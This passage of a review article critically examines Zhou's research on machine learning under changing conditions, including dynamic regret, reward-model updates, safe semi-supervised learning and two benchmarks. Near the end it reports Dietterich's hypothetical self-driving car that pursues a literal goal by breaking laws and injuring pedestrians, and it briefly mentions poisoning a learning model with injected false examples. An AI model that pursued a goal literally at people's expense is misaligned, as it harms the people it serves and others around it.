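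Zhang and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can improve on the √(T(1 + P_T)) rate for convex losses in general. Their argument splits the rounds into blocks and lets the best decision change between blocks. An adversary can then force the learner to start learning again in every block and incur the usual regret each time.

Neither bound is useful when change is fast enough. If the best decision jumps across the whole range in every round, the path length P_T can be as large as D × T. The new bound then grows in proportion to T, so it doesn't guarantee that regret per round shrinks, and the old bound grows even faster. A useful guarantee requires P_T to grow more slowly than T, which is a mathematical version of Zhou's assumption about recent data. Low dynamic regret also doesn't mean low loss, because the slowly changing decisions that the model is compared with may perform badly too.

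Ader's guarantee is also limited to convex loss functions, which roughly means that each has a bowl shape with no separate valleys, as in linear and logistic regression. The losses of deep neural networks are generally not convex in their weights, so the guarantee doesn't carry over to training them.

### Later improvements

Several later papers reduce the computation these methods need or strengthen their guarantees. In Ader, each expert must bring its decision back into the allowed region after every step, which can be the slowest part of the computation. In *Efficient Methods for Non-stationary Online Learning*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2023) let the experts work in a simple ball around that region and bring back only the final decision. The regret bound keeps the same rate, and in the example above the number of these operations falls from eight per round to one.

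Other work exploits the curvature of losses such as the squared and logistic losses, which gives the learner more information than convexity alone. *Non-stationary Online Learning for Curved Losses* (Zhang, Zhao and Sugiyama, 2025) proves a bound for such losses of about d·T^(1/3)·P_T^(2/3), where d is the number of features. Earlier work had the same rate with d^(10/3) in place of d. For ten features, that reduces the factor from about 2,150 to 10. In the running example, the new bound is about 460 × d, ignoring constants and logarithms. By this rough count it is lower than Ader's 1,000 only with one or two features, though it compares better as the change gets slower. The method also maintains a probability distribution over models, which takes more computation than Ader's handful of experts.

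Wang, Zhao and Zhou (2026), in *On the Relation Between Interval Regret and Dynamic Regret*, reduce the dependence on d further, to d^(2/3), with an efficient algorithm. They also construct cases where a learner has the best possible regret on every stretch of time, measured against the best fixed decision for that stretch, but not the best possible dynamic regret. Many researchers had expected the first to guarantee the second. For linear losses, such a learner's dynamic regret can be as large as T^(3/5)·P_T^(2/5), or about 1,600 in the running example instead of 1,000.

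The theory of forgetting has also improved. Wang, Zhao and Zhou (2026), in *Revisiting Weighted Strategy for Non-stationary Parametric Bandits and MDPs*, study problems in which the learner sees only the result of the option it chose, as when a website learns whether a visitor clicked on the one article it displayed. For one broad class of these problems, they improve the bound for forgetting from P_T^(1/5)·T^(4/5) to P_T^(1/4)·T^(3/4), ignoring other factors. With the same T and P_T, this lowers the bound modestly, from about 4,000 to 3,200. An earlier method that detects changes and restarts has an even better rate, which gives about 2,100, but Wang and colleagues argue that forgetting can work better in practice when the drift is gradual.

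Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Regret via Discounted-to-Dynamic Reduction*, give a general way to turn a guarantee about discounted past losses into one about dynamic regret. They apply it to Adam, a standard algorithm for training neural networks, which keeps two running averages of past gradients with forgetting rates β₁ and β₂. A comparable earlier analysis required β₂ to equal β₁². Xie and colleagues prove convergence for a range of settings with β₂ above β₁², under the added assumption that the gradients are bounded. In the common choice of β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, β₂ is above β₁². Their result covers non-convex losses, but it is about how well Adam trains a network and doesn't guarantee that a deployed network will adapt as its environment changes.

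### When the objective changes

For the rarely studied fourth change, Zhou offers three partial approaches.

The simplest change to handle is a new performance measure for a trained classifier. Suppose 10 of 1,000 trees are diseased and the classifier gives each tree a score. With a strict cut-off, it flags 5 trees, 4 of them correctly. It makes 7 errors in total, so its accuracy is 99.3% and its F-measure is 0.53. With a looser cut-off, it flags 20 trees, 9 of them correctly. Accuracy falls to 98.8%, but the F-measure rises to 0.60. If the operator's priority changes from accuracy to finding diseased trees, only the cut-off needs to change.

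Some changes of objective are harder, but Zhou points out that many performance measures are related, so a model trained for one is often a good starting point for another. He cites a 2013 method he developed with Li and Tsang, which uses auxiliary classifiers to optimise many different measures efficiently.

Pareto optimisation can prepare for a switch between objectives, but only if the developer knows them in advance. It looks for solutions that can't be improved on one objective without getting worse on another. Suppose one plan for the sensors has an error of 5% and uses 10 units of energy, a second has 8% and 4 units, and a third has 9% and 6 units. The second plan is better than the third on both counts, so the third drops out. The operators can start with the first plan and move to the second when energy becomes the priority. Evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly vary and select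 candidate solutions, are a common way to search for such solutions.

Sometimes users can't state their objective but can say which of two models they prefer. Zhou describes a 2018 method by Ding and himself that learns from such comparisons and assumes that the hidden objective combines known elements. Suppose the elements are accuracy and energy saved, with unknown weights a and b. One model scores 0.95 and 0.40, and another scores 0.90 and 0.60. A user who prefers the second must have 0.20b > 0.05a, so b is more than a quarter of a. Each further comparison narrows the range. If the user cares about something outside the list, such as how often the monitor raises false alarms at night, the method will fit the wrong objective.

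Developers of language models face a similar problem, because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers with high predicted rewards. *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a LAMDA paper co-authored by Zhou, describes how to adapt the reward model to data that arrive in a stream.

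Li and colleagues assume that the probability of preferring answer a to answer b is e^r(a)/(e^r(a) + e^r(b)), where r is the reward. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 would be preferred about 73% of the time. The reward is a weighted sum of features from the last layer of a language model. The usual method refits the weights to all past comparisons each time new ones arrive. Li and colleagues instead update the weights once for each comparison and then discard that comparison, so storage does not grow with the number of comparisons. The algorithm also selects the most uncertain pairs for feedback.

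In a test with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, each method could choose 6,400 comparisons from a large data set. The new method predicted 70.43% of preferences correctly after 1,489 seconds of training. The best alternative, which also chose uncertain pairs but refitted the weights to stored data, reached 69.82% in 4,982 seconds. The speed gain is clear, but the accuracy difference is about as large as the variation between runs. When both methods chose their comparisons at random, the new method's one-pass update was slightly less accurate, at 68.97% against 69.51%.

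This work only partly addresses Zhou's fourth change. Its theory assumes one fixed set of reward weights, so the objective is unstated but does not change. People change their minds, and a method that counts old comparisons as much as new ones would adapt slowly. The research on forgetting described above allows hidden weights to drift, in the simpler setting where the learner sees a numerical reward for each choice.

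## How much does this work contribute to reliable AI?

Each method described so far deals with one kind of change. Zhou also proposes a standard for judging a model under any kind of change, which gives "reliable" a fairly exact meaning.

### A limit on errors in rare cases

Zhou divides the possible inputs into a common region and a rare one. E₁ is the share of common cases that the model gets wrong, and E₂ is the share of rare cases. The developer wants

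E₁ ≤ ε₁ and E₂ ≤ ε₂, with ε₁ ≤ ε₂ ≤ ε

where ε is the highest error rate the user can bear. Each limit only has to hold with high probability, because a model learned from a random sample may turn out badly. If each holds with a probability of 95%, both hold together with a probability of at least 90%. The total error is

E = E₁ + γE₂

where the user sets γ according to how much the rare cases matter. With ε₁ = 0.02, ε₂ = ε = 0.10 and γ = 2, a model within both limits has an E of at most 0.02 + 2 × 0.10 = 0.22. Zhou's general bound, (1 + γ)ε, gives 0.30, because it applies the looser limit to both regions.

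Despite its name, E is a weighted score, not the share of all cases that go wrong. Suppose 1% of a forest monitor's readings are rare cases. A model exactly at both limits gets 2.08% of all readings wrong. If it instead fails on every rare case, it gets 2.98% wrong. Ordinary accuracy falls by only 0.9 percentage points, but E rises from 0.22 to 2.02.

Rare errors may also be the most harmful. Zhou argues that researchers should assume heavy-tailed distributions, in which extreme events are much more likely than under a normal distribution. Sample averages can then be misleading. Suppose the chance that a loss exceeds x is x^(−1.1), for any x of at least 1. The true mean loss is 11, and more than half of it comes from losses above 533, which occur about once in 1,000 cases. A developer who checks 1,000 cases has a 37% chance of seeing no such loss, and the sample average would then be expected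 to be only about 5. Standard training, which picks the model with the lowest average loss on the training data, becomes unreliable for the same reason. Zhou adds that smoothing, a common way to remove noise, may also remove rare signals that matter.

The target doesn't fully reflect this argument. E₂ counts errors, so missing a harmless leaf spot counts as much as missing a pest that kills the forest. The weight γ applies to the rare region as a whole. A developer worried about catastrophic losses would have to add to the target how much harm each error does.

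The target also sets a requirement without providing a way to meet it. To be 95% confident that E₂ is at most 0.10, a developer must test at least 29 rare cases and find no errors. If one reading in 1,000 is rare, that takes about 29,000 labelled readings, which cover only the kinds of rare case that already occur. Zhou wants the limit to hold "no matter what changes occur", but developers can't sample a disease that hasn't appeared yet, so any guarantee still needs assumptions like those behind the earlier methods.

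### Never worse than ignoring the unlabelled data

A worst-case guarantee is easier to give when the developer has a safe option to fall back on. Zhou mentions his group's work on semi-supervised learning, which trains a model on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. The unlabelled data sometimes make the model worse instead of better. In *Towards Making Unlabeled Data Never Hurt*, Li and Zhou (2011) presented S4VM, a method that aims never to do worse than training on the labelled examples alone.

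It builds on the support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that places the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the nearest examples. The usual semi-supervised version looks for a boundary through a region with few data points, labelled or not. When labels are scarce, several such boundaries often fit them equally well, and choosing the wrong one can be costly. S4VM considers several at once:

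1. It finds a handful of very different boundaries through sparse regions. Each implies a label for every unlabelled item.
2. It treats each boundary in turn as the truth. For any proposed set of labels, it counts the SVM's errors that the labels would correct, then subtracts λ times the number of correct answers they would spoil.
3. It chooses the labels whose lowest score across the boundaries is highest.

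Suppose the ordinary SVM has mislabelled trees 1 and 2 if boundary A is correct, and trees 2 and 3 if boundary B is correct. Relabelling tree 2 alone scores 1 under either boundary. With λ set to 3, as in Li and Zhou's larger experiment, relabelling trees 1 and 2 scores 2 under A but 1 − 3 = −2 under B. S4VM therefore changes only tree 2.

Keeping all of the SVM's labels scores zero under every candidate boundary, so the choice with the highest worst-case score never scores below zero. If the true labels match one of the candidate boundaries and λ is at least 1, S4VM is at least as accurate as the SVM. *Improvability Through Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019) makes clear that this guarantee is about accuracy on the unlabelled items used in training. The guarantee doesn't cover items that arrive later.

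Li and Zhou tested S4VM on 23 data sets. A standard semi-supervised SVM did significantly worse than the ordinary SVM in 12 cases with 10 labelled examples and in 17 cases with 100. S4VM never did significantly worse, and its average accuracy was close to that of the standard semi-supervised method. Their theorem assumes that the true labels match one of the candidate boundaries, but Li and Zhou concede that this was seldom true, so the theorem doesn't explain most of this success. They suggest that S4VM benefits from combining several models, as ensembles do. *The Pessimistic Limits and Possibilities of Margin-based Losses in Semi-supervised Learning* (2016) argues that a safe semi-supervised SVM is impossible in the worst case without untestable assumptions like the theorem's.

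In later work, Guo and colleagues review methods for handling unlabelled data that don't match the labelled data. Some discard or down-weight unlabelled items from irrelevant classes, and others correct for a different distribution. Guo and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against the degree of mismatch, from 0 to 1, and reporting the lowest accuracy as well as the average. This makes the worst case measurable, but only for the mismatches that a tester thinks to create. They consider it an unsolved question when mismatched data help or harm.

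These methods can always fall back on the labelled data, but a deployed monitor cannot do so when a new disease appears, because its old model has no label for that disease.

### Dietterich's robust AI

Zhou describes his goal as crucial for "robust artificial intelligence", a phrase he takes from Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University. Dietterich made it the theme of his 2016 presidential address to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Gan reports that Dietterich cited the work of Zhou's team in that address, and concludes that Chinese researchers had given future AI a highly forward-looking theoretical basis.

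The published version of the address, *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2017), confirms the citation but doesn't support such a strong conclusion. Dietterich cites the 2014 paper by Da, Yu and Zhou as one of five on classes missing from the training data, and doesn't discuss it further. He also cites a 2012 paper on isolation forest, the outlier detector that SENCForest builds on, because his group used the detector in an experiment. He thanks more than twenty people for suggestions, including Zhou.

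In that experiment, the researchers trained an isolation forest on the letters A and B and treated C to Z as new. To miss fewer than 5% of the new letters, it had to reject 50% of the known ones. Under the limits used above, missing 5% of rare cases would be acceptable, but rejecting 50% of common ones is 25 times the limit. SENCForest, with its added boundary, might do better.

Dietterich had met the same problem in practice. His group trained a vision system to identify 54 groups of freshwater insects, then realised that real stream samples would also contain leaves, twigs and other species. They had the system reject images when its confidence was low, but it wrongly rejected more than 20% of the known insects and accepted more than 20% of the new objects.

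The article lists five things that a high-stakes system must withstand: mistakes by its operators, badly specified goals, cyberattacks, errors in its model of the world, and aspects of the world that the model leaves out. Dietterich concentrates on the last two, and Zhou's agenda mostly concerns them too. In the slides for a later talk, *What High-Reliability Human Organizations can Teach Us about Robust Artificial Intelligence*, Dietterich adds sensor failures and breakdowns in human teams.

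Making fewer errors when conditions change would do little to stop a capable system from pursuing goals its developers never intended. Dietterich imagines a passenger who tells a self-driving car to get to the airport as soon as possible. A car that took this literally might break laws or injure pedestrians. Coping perfectly with snow, unfamiliar road signs and a broken camera would only make it better at pursuing the wrong goal. Zhou's work on changing objectives helps a model switch to a new goal, but it doesn't provide a way to check that the goal is what people really want.

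Continued learning may even make cyberattacks easier. Guo and colleagues describe attacks that inject false unlabelled examples into the training data to cause wrong predictions. A model that keeps learning from its data stream gives an attacker more opportunities to do this.

### Tests built on the four changes

Two evaluations are based on Zhou's list. *OEBench* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2023) collects 55 real data streams on subjects such as air quality and electricity prices. It covers the items on the list except changing objectives. Its five researchers worked at the National University of Singapore, the University of California, Berkeley, and the company 4Paradigm, so the test is independent of Nanjing University.

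They found that the other changes were common. In 80% of the data sets, drift detectors flagged a shift in more than 10% of the time windows. In 40% of the data sets, more than 5% of the items had missing values. Nobody knows when the real shifts took place, so the accuracy of the drift figures depends on the detectors.

Diao and colleagues then ran ten learning algorithms, testing each on a window of data before training it on that window. No algorithm was best throughout. One called iCaRL, which keeps a small store of old examples, had an error of 13.6% on room-occupancy data, compared with 21.4% for a plain neural network. On insect data it did worse than the plain network, at 30.6% against 26.9%.

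More data didn't always help either. On Beijing air-quality data, a decision tree trained on all 11 past windows had a loss of 0.347 on the next window, compared with 0.299 for a tree trained on only the latest five. This fits Zhou's case for discounting old data. In another data stream, where rainfall normally ranged from 0 to 100, a single value of 999,990 sent a neural network's loss towards infinity.

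This is good evidence that Zhou identified a real problem. It provides little evidence about his group's solutions, because the ten algorithms included none of LAMDA's methods for new classes, changing features or dynamic regret.

Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments*, covered all four changes. All five researchers were at Nanjing University, and four gave LAMDA email addresses, so this test is not independent of the agenda. TabPFN v2 is a neural network pretrained on many synthetic tables. Given a labelled table and some new rows, it predicts the new rows' labels without further training. Cheng and colleagues compared it with three tree-based methods and three other neural networks.

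To test the detection of new classes, they withheld each class in turn on four data sets and measured AUC, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Their table shows TabPFN v2 ahead on only two of the data sets, though they write that it did best on all four. Its scores were 0.511, 0.522, 0.533 and 0.667, so on three of the four it did little better than chance.

They also conclude that TabPFN v2 is especially vulnerable to lost features, but its results are better than that suggests. With 40% of the features missing, its accuracy on two-class tasks fell from 0.852 to 0.725, the third-smallest drop of the seven models. On regression tasks, its error rose from 0.928 to 1.034 but was still the lowest of all, while the three tree-based methods had errors above 1.5. TabPFN v2 can't use features added after training, so it drops them.

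The tree-based method XGBoost stayed ahead of TabPFN v2 under shifting distributions, though by less when only the inputs had changed. When the measure of success varied, TabPFN v2 was competitive on accuracy but weaker on measures that give rare classes more weight. That weakness is a concern for anyone who accepts Zhou's argument about rare cases.

Cheng and colleagues recommend tree-based methods overall, but the average ranks are close, at 3.37 for CatBoost, the best tree-based method, and 3.53 for TabPFN v2. At least one component of the ranking also looks odd, because random forest ranks best for changing features but came sixth of seven on two-class tasks when 40% of the features were missing. The overall ranking is therefore a weak basis for choosing between the models.

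### Do large pretrained models make the agenda unnecessary?

Zhou assumed that a developer could not prepare a model for every change in advance. Large pretrained models challenge that assumption because their broad training data already cover many changes. A pest new to one forest is often well known in another, so a language model that has read about it might identify it from a description. The user can also state a new goal in plain words or put a few recent examples in the prompt, and the model may adapt without changing its weights. This objection seems strongest for changing objectives, where Zhou had the least to offer.

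It is less convincing for shifting distributions. A pretrained model has no information about events after its training unless someone supplies it. A user who adds recent examples to the prompt must decide how far back to go, which is the window-length problem again. A disease that nobody has described is still a new class, even for a model trained on everything written, although a capable model might detect that the case fits no known disease.

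The TabPFN v2 results show that pretraining alone doesn't remove the difficulty. But they date from May 2025, and TabPFN v2 is a poor stand-in for a large language model because it is much smaller and was trained on synthetic tables, which contain no information about pests or forests. Cheng and colleagues cite a 2024 version of TabPFN, by Helli and colleagues, for distributions that shift over time, but did not include it in their comparison. Guo and colleagues list as an open question how robust language models are when trained further on unlabelled data.

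In August 2026, responding to enthusiasm for large models, Zhou told Gan that no single model suits every task and that the industry is somewhat superstitious about large ones. He said that using a large model where a small one would do wastes computing power and may backfire through overdesign. OEBench offers some support. On one air-quality stream, TabNet, a complex network, had a loss of 1.942, against 0.166 for a simple three-layer network. But Diao and colleagues trained TabNet from scratch, so the result doesn't count against pretrained models.

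Zhou's reply is mainly about cost and suitability. It is reasonable in the case of a cheap sensor in a forest, but it does not settle whether a large model would handle change better than LAMDA's methods do. A direct test would be to run both on the same data streams, recorded after the large model's training ended. Neither OEBench nor the TabPFN v2 evaluation makes this comparison.

Gan reports that the team has two next aims. One is learnware, Zhou's proposal for sharing trained models with a specification of what each can do. Many models could then work together without revealing their training data. Zhou connected the idea with robustness in his 2016 essay, which cites Dietterich's address. Learnware would offer an alternative to a single large model. For example, a monitor in its first hard winter might use a model from a colder region. But the specifications would have to show when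 a model no longer fits its surroundings, which is much the same problem as detecting change. The other aim is to make models more trustworthy and reliable, but Gan doesn't say how.

Gan also makes large claims about applications. According to the article, the team led a major project for seven years that gave China a technical advantage in a key field, and reviewers said the results far exceeded expectations. The team also set up a joint laboratory with a leading Chinese company, followed by a research centre in 2025, and the company says the team's original results lead the industry. Gan names neither the project nor the company and gives no measurements, so an outsider can't tell which methods the team used or whether they worked better than ordinary retraining.
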